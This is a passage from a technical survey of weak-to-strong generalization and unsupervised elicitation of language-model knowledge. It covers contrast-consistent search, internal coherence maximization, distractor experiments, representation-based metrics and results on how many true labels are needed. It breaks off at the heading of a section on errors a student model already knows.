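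This would greatly reduce the truth's head start. The quirks of one small model appear in very little text, so a student has to learn them from the labels, but it will have seen common human opinions millions of times before fine-tuning. In terms of the earlier calculation, a head start of 500 nats might be realistic against a small model's errors but far too optimistic against a common human misconception.

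One possible reply is that the intended concept only has to be one of a manageable number of natural candidates, which people can then look for evidence to tell apart. One commenter is optimistic for this reason, despite doubting that natural abstractions are unique. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the competing candidates predict most of them equally well. People would need labels for cases where the candidates differ and the right answer is known, or some other sign of truth inside the model. Researchers have also tried to find such signs without labels.

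### Observations that would separate the views

A direct test would count how many clean labels different models need to learn each of several concepts, such as "tree", "correct answer" and "what most people would answer". The models should differ in architecture, training method and data. If the intended concepts are natural, nearly all the counts should be low and stay low as models become more capable. If more capable models divide the world differently, the counts should start to rise once a model is much better than people at the task. The similarity scores used by Huh and colleagues and by their critics can't show which happens, because they combine all concepts into one number.

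Data that people didn't write would make the test more convincing. Results on pictures already offer some support. The main vision model in Koepke and colleagues' study learned from images alone, yet it matched language models fairly well in how it related broad categories to each other. After they averaged each category's pictures into a single point, the correlation between the two kinds of model was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So there is reasonable evidence that everyday categories of physical objects are natural, at least in outline.

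The same test would be much harder to run on values. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a model trained only on images may have no opportunity to learn such a concept. Questions with popular but wrong answers can show whether a model has learned what is true or what people say, because someone can check the facts. But people disagree about what is fair, so it is often unclear which cases would show that a model had learned what is fair and not just what people call fair.

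## Does truth stand out inside a model without any labels?

One way to test whether truth is salient to a model is to search its activations for any strong, consistent pattern without using labels, which may be wrong. If the difference between true and false dominates the activations, the search should find it. Such methods do surprisingly well on standard datasets, but they often fail when something else in the data is more prominent than truth.

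### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns was also the first author on OpenAI's experiments with weak labels a year later. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both.

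The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text. The loss for each pair is:

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

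The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always giving both texts 50%, so the second term rewards confidence. Two answers of 50% have a loss of 0.25, while 90% and 10% have a loss of 0.01. If the probe gives both texts 90%, the loss is 1.45.

This loss divides the questions into two groups but doesn't show which group has the answer "yes". Burns, Ye and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set. This requires true labels, but only for one two-way choice, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%. They describe a way to make the choice without labels, using statements joined by "and", but they didn't use it in their evaluation.

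They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had already been trained on nine of the datasets, so the averages exclude it. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Zero-shot prompting reached 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers adjusted the outputs to give equal numbers of each answer. A linear classifier trained on true labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between adjusted prompting and the classifier. CCS did much better than prompting on some models and slightly worse on one.

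CCS can also succeed where a model's answers are unreliable. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the adjusted zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt did not mislead most of the other models, so this is only limited evidence that a probe can find correct answers when the model's output is wrong.

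### Other features that satisfy the loss

Features other than truth can also have a low CCS loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach a loss of zero. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana" and the other half "shed". A probe could give every banana question p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, and every shed question the reverse. Each pair adds up to 1 and leaves no uncertainty, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's output depends only on which of the two words appears.

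A probe that detected only the word "banana" would not work, because both texts in a pair contain it and would get the same probability. The probe has to detect a combination, such as "banana" with "Yes" or "shed" with "No". But correctness is also a combination of the question's content and the answer. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the answer word alone and leaves both kinds of combination.

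The theorem shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance level. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. PCA and k-means clustering, two standard methods that ignore consistency, also picked out the inserted word.

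In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews, and included her randomly chosen opinion of each film. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt didn't state her opinion of the text. It gave examples in which she identified the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong topic because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate.

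The Alice experiments don't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. That would still be the wrong feature, but a less interesting one than her beliefs.

### How much of the method survives?

Real questions wouldn't have "banana" added to them, and without such additions the same methods classified the film reviews well. The theorem shows that consistency can't single out truth, but truth may still be salient. The theorem also makes the successes of CCS better evidence of salience. If truth and countless other features satisfy the loss equally well, a probe that finds truth probably does so because truth is prominent in the activations. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their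 accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that what both methods find depends mostly on prominence.

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, has argued that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth. Researchers could then list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts text probably also represents what many groups believe, and each group's beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Stricter consistency checks would have the same problem.

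Defenders of the approach also suggest using questions that people can't answer. A feature for "what people would say" should give no clear answer to these, while one for the model's own knowledge might. This would help in some cases, but people can be confident and wrong, like someone who watches a doctored video of a diamond and is sure that the diamond is safe.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair to the method that changes the step that subtracts averages. It groups similar pairs of activations and normalizes each group separately to remove distracting features. In a later test on mathematics problems with an expert's opinion in the prompt, Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve on the original method.

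### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score each possible set by how well a pretrained model can predict every label from all the others:

score = α × sum of log P(label | its question, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

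The first term is called mutual predictability. If the labels follow a concept the model recognizes, it might give each of 100 labels a probability of 90%, and the log probabilities would sum to −10.5. If the labels look arbitrary and the probabilities are only 60%, the sum is −51. The second term counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without this term, the search can give every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

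There are too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It changes labels where necessary to resolve contradictions.
4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount Δ, it still keeps the set with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time.

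With the published settings, the search accepts a 2-point drop in its score about 82% of the time at the start and about 21% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting drops early helps it escape a bad set of initial labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Unlike CCS, ICM can also identify which side is "true", because the model has already learned what the words "True" and "False" mean.

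The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the labels ICM found. The table compares their accuracy with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
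| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that they could not have supervised well. The team also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Scored by a separate Anthropic reward model, the assistant did about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code.

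ICM's reward model was less successful when the researchers tested it directly. With 5,000 comparisons, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. That model reached 66% on two difficult sets, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. A method that only brings out what a model already knows cannot fill such gaps in its knowledge.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told this rule, and ICM did no better than chance. A search for one word would solve the task, but nothing in the poems or the prompt connects "better" with the sun, so nothing would lead the model to group the poems this way.

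*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a way to connect these results with the measures of salience based on description length. In this paper, the most coherent behaviour is the one that takes the fewest bits to encode using the pretrained model. On this account, ICM favours labels that take few bits to encode this way, whether or not they are true.

### What random labels can do

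Much of ICM's success may come from simpler effects. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt, which alone recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many true labels. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model within one point of prompts with true labels. Random labels contain no information about the intended concept, so the improvement must come from the examples themselves, which show the model what the questions and answers look like.

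True labels still helped on the mathematics problems, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached 68% with true ones. A simple alternative to ICM closed 83–100% of the remaining gap by using the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next and removing contradictions between rounds.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results. On TruthfulQA, the rule for contradictions depended on the true labels. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, so the rule forced them to share a label. If the model correctly labeled one of them as wrong, it labeled the others correctly too. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and without true labels nobody would know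 when to stop.

Fine-tuning on true labels improved by about 10 points when Shrivastava and colleagues used around 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000. The simple unsupervised methods they tested improved less, and in most cases didn't improve at all or fell almost to chance. The researchers conclude that large sets of true labels probably teach the model something new. They did not test ICM itself at this size.

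### When something else is more salient

Standard datasets are unusually favourable to these methods because they rarely contain another feature that stands out as much as truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, PCA, repeated prompting with the model's own predictions, and probes trained on true labels for the easy task of saying which of two numbers is larger.

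They first added distractors to mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which was right only half the time, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the two solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. The model presumably encodes all these features, so the drop in accuracy depends on how prominent each one is.

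The most worrying results come from data with no added distractors. One such dataset contains political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the same was true of every method except combinations of many PCA probes. In a similar test on online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about sexual explicitness.

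Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA worked about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. The other test was to recognize malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers had an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance). It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

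Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that had no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions middling scores. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that treated both kinds of question alike. The share was below 60% for every method, including some that judged the mathematics well, so a method's confidence was a poor guide to whether a question had a correct answer.

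The mix of mathematics and politics is artificial, and some methods just separated the two kinds of question. The study also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods, so it doesn't show how a student trained on weak labels would perform on the same data.

### Labels that choose between concepts

These failures suggest that weak labels have a limited but important use. If a model already represents both factual accuracy and political leaning, the labels only have to indicate which one people want.

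Suppose the two concepts give different answers for half of the statements, and a supervisor is right 70% of the time with random errors. Only the statements on which the concepts differ help choose between them. Among 42 labels, about 21 will be on such statements, and most of those 21 will match the correct concept with 97% probability. A student that copied this supervisor perfectly would be right only 70% of the time, but one that used the labels only to choose a concept could be as accurate as its own knowledge allows. The choice is usually even easier for CCS, where the labels only need to settle which group means "yes".

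An unexpected concept like "mentions the sun" might need many more labels because the model would initially assign it a low probability. Using labels this way resembles the idealized method of Somerstep and colleagues, which uses weak labels only to choose among the strong model's own concepts.

Canavan and colleagues tried something similar by combining unsupervised probes with labels from the number-comparison task. Political leaning doesn't predict which number is larger, so these labels should in principle have ruled it out. The combined methods did better than the others only sometimes. Labels on the actual task might work better, since the concept wouldn't have to carry over from numbers to politics, but a weak supervisor would make more mistakes on them.

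The kind of mistake matters even more here than the number of mistakes. If the supervisor in the example errs only by following political leaning, all its errors fall on the half of the statements where the two concepts differ. It is still right on 70% of all statements, but it is wrong on 60% of those that distinguish the concepts. Its labels therefore fit political leaning better, and adding more of them would only make the wrong choice more certain.

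## Can one tell how well a student has generalized without true labels?

Computing a PGR requires true labels. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, and they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks from this process to guard against tuning their methods to those labels. Measurements that don't use true labels can help choose among supervisors, but they can't show that a student has improved on its supervisor without some assumption about the true labels.

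### Three signs of the intended concept

Burns and colleagues suggested three properties that the right generalization should have and that one can check without true labels. The student should sometimes disagree with its supervisor, since otherwise it copies the supervisor's errors. The concept it is meant to learn should be natural to it, so that eliciting the concept doesn't change the model much. Its answers should be consistent, for example when someone rephrases or negates a question.

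A student has to disagree with its supervisor to improve on it, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them is right. If they answer 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions differently, the student could be anywhere from 20 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor to 20 points less accurate. Naturalness doesn't show which is right either, because common human opinions can be as natural to a model as the truth. Nor does consistency, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass the consistency test in CCS, as Farquhar and colleagues proved.

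A wrong concept can pass all three tests at once. Suppose the labels are meant to mark political statements as factually correct or incorrect, and the student learns to sort them by political leaning instead. It will often disagree with its supervisor. Political leaning was more prominent than accuracy in the models that Canavan and colleagues tested, so the concept is natural enough. And since the opposite of a left-wing statement is usually right-wing, the student will rarely contradict itself.

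### What the supervisor misses and the student could learn

A more quantitative approach compares the two models' representations before the student trains on any weak labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a metric based on this comparison for models in which training adjusts only a linear function on top of fixed representations.

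Suppose the student's dataset has *n* examples. Any set of predictions for them is a list of *n* numbers. The matrix P_w keeps the part of such a list that the supervisor can produce from the main directions of its representation and removes the rest. P_s does the same for the student. If I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged, then I − P_w keeps only what the supervisor misses, and

P_s (I − P_w) × true labels

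is the part of the truth that the supervisor misses but the student could have expressed. The weak labels leave this part out, so the student never learns it. Anything that both models miss makes no difference to the comparison, because the ceiling model would miss it too. Xue and colleagues prove that the average squared size of this list is approximately the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's on new inputs. The proof assumes that the rest of each representation, outside the main directions, is either very small or too unstructured to affect predictions on new inputs.

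This formula still contains the true labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues consider the worst case. They compute the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the combined matrix can stretch any list. The squared gap between student and ceiling is then at most the squared norm times the average squared label. The average squared label is the same for every supervisor, so a smaller norm should mean a better student.

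Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and the student has a feature that equals it exactly. The supervisor's only useful feature is a mixture, with 60% of its variance from the truth and 40% from unrelated noise. If we draw the two features as arrows, they are about 39 degrees apart. The predictions are then:

supervisor: 0.6 × truth + 0.49 × noise, with a squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40

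student: 0.6 × truth, with a squared error of 0.16

The student has no feature for the noise, so that part of the error disappears, but it still predicts only 60% of the true value because the supervisor does. The norm is the sine of the angle between the arrows, so it would be 0 if they coincided and 1 if they were at right angles, in which case the student would learn nothing. Here the norm is about 0.63, and its square, 0.40, is a valid but loose upper limit on the student's actual gap of 0.16.

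The norm can be near zero even when the student has gained nothing over its supervisor. Two models with identical representations would score close to zero, because the supervisor would miss hardly anything that the student could express. The metric estimates how far the student falls short of its ceiling, but it doesn't measure the student's improvement over its supervisor.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic to be informative. If P_s and P_w were exact projections and the student had even one more main direction than the supervisor, some direction in the student's space would be at right angles to everything the supervisor can express. The norm would then be 1 for every such supervisor, good or bad. In practice the projections are soft, meaning that a direction of strength λ keeps a share λ/(λ + β) of its size. With β at 0.1, a direction of strength 0.9 keeps 90% and one of strength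 0.1 keeps half. This softness allows the norm to differ between supervisors, but the result then depends on the chosen values of β and the cutoff for a "main" direction.

### Three tests of the metric

Xue and colleagues tested the metric in three settings. In each, they trained one student on labels from many supervisors and checked whether a lower norm went with lower student error.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What training changed |
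|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | Linear function only |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear classifier only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | The whole model |

Xue and colleagues report strong rank correlations in all three settings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the metric puts the supervisors in exactly the right order. The result for Qwen-7B is the most surprising, because full fine-tuning breaks the assumption that the representation stays fixed. For that model, they used activations from all layers of the original pretrained model, after the last layer alone had given worse results.

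The metric also reflected differences that model size did not. Some of the smaller molecular supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the smaller ones had trained for longer. Among the smaller language models, size predicted the student's error poorly, while the norm still tracked it closely. But size is a weak baseline. A better one would be the supervisor's own accuracy on held-out data, which is available whenever the supervisor learned from true labels. The 150 molecular models had between 1 and 50 rounds of pretraining, so some were probably bad supervisors in ways that many measures would detect.

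The test with Qwen-7B also used true labels to choose its settings. For each dataset, Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations of settings and reported the one with the best correlation, which they could identify only because they knew the students' true errors. This is a smaller problem than it could be, because even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6. They used the same settings for all three molecule tasks.

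A larger limitation is that each test used only one student. The results therefore support using the metric to pick a supervisor for a given student and task, but not to choose between students or to identify which of several tasks a student has learned well. The metric also can't be used to compare training methods. Because it uses only the pretrained representations, it gives the same value for ordinary training and for the confidence loss, although Burns and colleagues found very different PGRs for the two.

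### Misfit and the quality of a representation

Misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels, depends on how training went. Charikar and colleagues proved that misfit can set a minimum for the student's gain. Li and Cai note that Charikar's group had already used it to help choose among students with different supervisors.

One has to measure the misfit on new inputs. If the student in the two-dimensional example also has very many tiny features, benign overfitting brings its misfit on the training data close to zero, so the student seems to have merely copied its supervisor. On new inputs the misfit is 0.24, which equals the student's gain.

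The student with the largest misfit isn't necessarily the best, either. If a supervisor has a squared error of 5 and its student has a misfit of 4, the student's error is 1. If another supervisor has an error of 10 and its student has a misfit of 6, that student improves more on its supervisor but has an error of 4. Comparing the two students requires knowing the supervisors' errors, and measuring those requires true labels.

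Other research tries to judge a representation by its geometry alone, without using a supervisor. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) compared seven such metrics on 260 image models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations with correct labels and checked which metrics predicted the classifier's accuracy.

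The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates one would need to describe where the data lie in the space of activations. It can be estimated from each point's two nearest neighbours:

intrinsic dimension = 1 / average of ln(distance to second neighbour / distance to nearest neighbour)

In a space with many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is only slightly further away than its nearest. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two distances averages 0.1, so that the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away, the estimated dimension is 10. Models with lower estimated dimensions tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations ranging from −0.76 for recognizing flowers to only −0.18 for recognizing scenes.

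How well each metric tracked accuracy depended on the type of model. For ResNets, intrinsic dimension had no significant relationship with accuracy on four of the six main datasets. RankMe, which measures how evenly the activations vary across directions, was only weakly to moderately related to accuracy across all the models together, but within single model families the relationship was significant in 23 of 24 cases. Another metric, which measures how tightly the activations cluster, worked well on five datasets for models trained without labels and on none for models trained with them.

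This is a reason for caution about the results with one student. A metric that ranks models well within one family can fail across families, and one needs true labels to find out where it fails. Arputharaj and colleagues also studied only image classification with correct labels. Their metrics might help predict a student's ceiling, but they contain no information about the supervisor, so they can't show which of its errors the student has copied.

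### Estimating accuracy directly

Some methods for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data predate weak-to-strong generalization. The simplest is to count confident answers. If a model gives its answer a probability above some threshold on 83% of the inputs, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) shows that a fixed confidence threshold can be unreliable for estimating accuracy. On one set of photographs, a threshold of 0.7 gave an estimate of 93.3%, and the true accuracy was 93.4%. But on two sets of digits that looked different from the training data, the same threshold gave estimates of 10% and 44%, when the true accuracies were 25% and 64%.

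Their alternative estimates accuracy from how much the new data differ from the training data. They made thousands of datasets with known labels by changing the backgrounds of images and rotating, shifting or recolouring the images. The further a dataset's activations were from those of the training data, the lower the classifier's accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. A straight line fitted to this relationship predicted 26% accuracy on the first set of digits, which was nearly right, but underestimated accuracy on the second by 14 points. Its estimate was also off by almost 14 points on the photographs for which the fixed threshold had worked well.

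Another approach is to train two copies of a model that differ only in random details, such as the order of the examples, and count how often they disagree. Suppose both copies answer the same 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and guess on the rest. They disagree on half of the guesses, or 10% of the questions, and each is wrong on 10%, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. A related method, agreement-on-the-line, uses many models. When agreement between pairs of models on new data rises in a straight line with their agreement on familiar data, accuracy often follows nearly the same line, so one can estimate accuracy on the new data without labeling it.

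Weak labels undermine all of these methods in the same way. Suppose the copies reliably answer 70% of the questions correctly, answer 20% at random, and apply the same wrong rule, learned from their supervisor, to the remaining 10%. They still disagree on only 10% of the questions, but each is now wrong on 20%. The copies repeat the supervisor's errors with high confidence from one run to the next, so these methods can't distinguish those errors from correct answers.

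Calibration has the same problem. One can choose a confidence threshold that gives the right accuracy on labelled data, but if the only labels come from the supervisor, this accuracy is the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor. An estimator tuned this way predicts how often the student would match its supervisor on new questions.

The evidence on language models gives little reason to expect confidence to show how well a student has generalized. Canavan and colleagues found that the confidence of their methods poorly predicted whether a question had a correct answer. Comparing the student with independently developed models would help if those models made different mistakes, but Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

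### Two worlds with the same data

Li and Cai prove that no method can reliably avoid such failures without true labels. They construct two worlds that look the same without those labels but call for opposite decisions.

Every input has three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student can use u and z but not v. Two supervisors label the inputs as follows:

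supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

Training fits the student to the labels as well as its features allow, so a student of supervisor 1 learns 2u + z and drops the v term. Its misfit is the average of v², which is 1. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other. The first three rows of the table show squared errors and their difference.

| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
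|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 when mixing labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Dropping v makes the student worse in the world where the v in the weak labels is correct, and better in the world where it has the wrong sign. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are the same in both worlds, because none of them depends on the true labels. Any method that uses only these must therefore behave the same way in both, so in at least one world it will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time. Adding more unlabelled data or training more students on the same supervisors doesn't help.

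This isn't because the student is too weak to be useful. Trained on true labels, it would have a squared error of 1 in both worlds, well below either supervisor's, so there is a gap to recover in each case. If we apply the PGR formula to squared errors, the student of supervisor 1 recovers −44% of the gap in one world and 29% in the other.

The example also shows that the size of a student's gain and the size of its error are separate questions, since the student has the larger gain in the second world but the smaller error in the first. Choosing how to mix the supervisors is a third problem. Without true labels, the safest choice is to weight the supervisors equally, which in either world adds 0.25 to the squared error compared with the best weights.

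For any student that is the best fit within a flat set of functions, such as those a linear probe can compute, the missing piece has a simple form:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (truth × the part of the weak labels that the student dropped)

The misfit can be measured without true labels, but the average on the right depends on the truth, and here it is +1 in one world and −1 in the other. When the student's features can express the truth completely, this average is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The misfit theorem doesn't contradict this result, because it assumes that the average is zero, which unlabelled data can't establish.

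Li and Cai derive their exact results for linear learners, for which training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the two students. Linear probes trained with squared error have this property, and so does gradient descent on such a probe if it starts from zero and stops at a preset time. Full fine-tuning doesn't have it, except where a linear approximation is good enough, and neither do procedures that choose a new stopping time for each set of labels.

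The problem also applies to nonlinear students, although linearity lets Li and Cai work out exactly which information is missing. A student trained only on a given set of weak labels will be the same whatever the true labels are, so its outputs alone can't show which possible true labels are correct. With a pretrained student, we may have good reason to think one possibility likelier, because the model was trained on a great deal of accurate text. But this relies on an assumption about how pretraining relates to the truth, which the unlabelled data can't confirm.

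### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Someone who knows roughly how good the ceiling is can already say something about the gain. If the ceiling's squared error is at most ρ², Li and Cai's result implies that the gain lies in this range:

misfit − 2ρ√misfit ≤ gain ≤ misfit + 2ρ√misfit

In the example, the misfit and the ceiling's error are both 1, so the gain is between −1 and 3, and the two worlds are the two ends of this range. If the ceiling's error were at most 0.16, the gain would be between 0.2 and 1.8, and the student would certainly have improved on its supervisor. In general, improvement is certain when the misfit is more than four times the ceiling's error. This rule is useful because the ceiling's error might be known from similar tasks, but one must still trust that the new task is no harder for the student. The rule applies to squared error and linear students.

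Knowing how the supervisors learned can also help. Suppose each supervisor is the best fit to the truth that its features allow, and we know those features. Then its labels determine part of the truth exactly, and only the parts that no supervisor can express remain unknown. Li and Cai show that we can compute every gain if the students' functions contain nothing from these unknown parts. We can still choose among the students if their functions all contain the same amount from the unknown parts.

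With a single supervisor of this type, the gain can be computed only when it can't be positive. The supervisor is already the best function its features allow, and the condition limits the student to what those features can express. Several supervisors with different features avoid this problem, because together they can reveal more of the truth than any one of them can express. For language models, though, nobody can write down the rule that turns the truth into a supervisor's labels.

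A third kind of assumption concerns the supervisors' errors. Suppose there are at least three supervisors, and each one's labels equal the truth multiplied by some gain, plus noise. If each supervisor's noise is uncorrelated with the predictions of the students that the others train, unlabelled data are enough to determine how to weight the supervisors, up to a single scale factor. The gains themselves remain unknown. It isn't enough for the supervisors' errors to be uncorrelated with one another, because the students may retain only some of those errors, and the assumption concerns the ones they retain. Supervisors that share misconceptions would violate it. Neither this assumption nor the one about how supervisors learned can be checked without true labels.

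### The price in true labels

A modest number of true labels can supply the missing information, because they only have to settle a few specific questions. In the two-world example, the two possible truths have opposite signs on every input, so one correct label is enough to identify the world. Real problems have noisy labels and many more than two possibilities, and the number of labels needed then depends on the decision to be made.

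Choosing how to weight several supervisors is relatively cheap. With *n* randomly chosen true labels, Li and Cai bound the expected extra error compared with the best weights:

expected extra error ≤ V × d / n

Here V is an upper bound on the squared size of the true labels, after subtracting anything already known about the truth. *d* counts the directions in which the candidate students differ and the truth is still unknown. It is at most the number of supervisors minus one, however large the student's representation is. With five supervisors and V equal to 1, 400 labels keep the expected extra error below 0.01. If knowing how the supervisors learned lets us halve *d*, 200 labels are enough. In simulations with two, four and eight unresolved directions, the extra error grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of directions. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by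 more than a constant factor.

Certifying that a student has improved takes about four times as many labels when the gain is half as large. Checking many candidates at once can also require more labels. In one simulation, Li and Cai wanted at most a 10% chance of getting the sign of any candidate's gain wrong. When judging every candidate depended on the same unknown about the truth, about 100 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 candidates. When each candidate depended on a different unknown, 2 candidates needed 175 labels and 256 needed 749.

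For yes-or-no tasks, one can compare the student with its supervisor using fewer labels by labelling only the questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of questions and the student is right on 60% of those, it is 4 points more accurate than its supervisor. About 100 labelled disagreements would put that 60% two standard errors above an even split, while a random sample would need about 500 questions to contain as many disagreements. If the student were right on only 55% of the disagreements, about 400 of them would have to be labelled.

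This would show that the student is more accurate than its supervisor, but not how accurate it is. The two agree on the other 80% of questions, and they could both be wrong. Estimating the student's accuracy requires labeling some of those questions too, which is also the only way to detect the errors it has copied from the supervisor.

At some point it is better to train the student on the true labels directly. If even the best mixture of supervisors leaves an excess error of R, choosing among mixtures can't remove it, whereas direct training keeps improving. In Li and Cai's model, the advantage of weak supervision ends at around

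n ≈ noise variance × (effective dimension of the task − d) / R

With a noise variance of 1, an effective dimension of 100, four unresolved directions and an R of 0.1, this happens at about 960 labels. The formula assumes an idealized setting with normally distributed data, and all of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic, so the figures indicate how the number of labels needed scales, not how many a real project would need.

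In one of these experiments, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. It is not yet known whether real supervisors behave like this. A metric like that of Xue and colleagues could narrow a long list of supervisors to a few candidates, so that true labels are needed only for the final choice.

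Errors on rare questions are the hardest to detect. If the student has copied a serious error on a type of question that makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 true labels has a 37% chance of containing no such question. Unlabelled data wouldn't reveal the error either, because the student and supervisor would agree on the wrong answer. Someone would have to suspect that type of question in advance and get true labels for it.

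## Would the same happen with human supervisors?

Most weak-to-strong experiments use a small model in place of the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this could make the results look better than they would with people. First, pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write, so it may copy human errors much more easily than a small model's errors. Second, the pretraining text shows people doing many of the tasks in question, so the labels may only have to bring out an ability already demonstrated in that text.

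### Errors the student already knows

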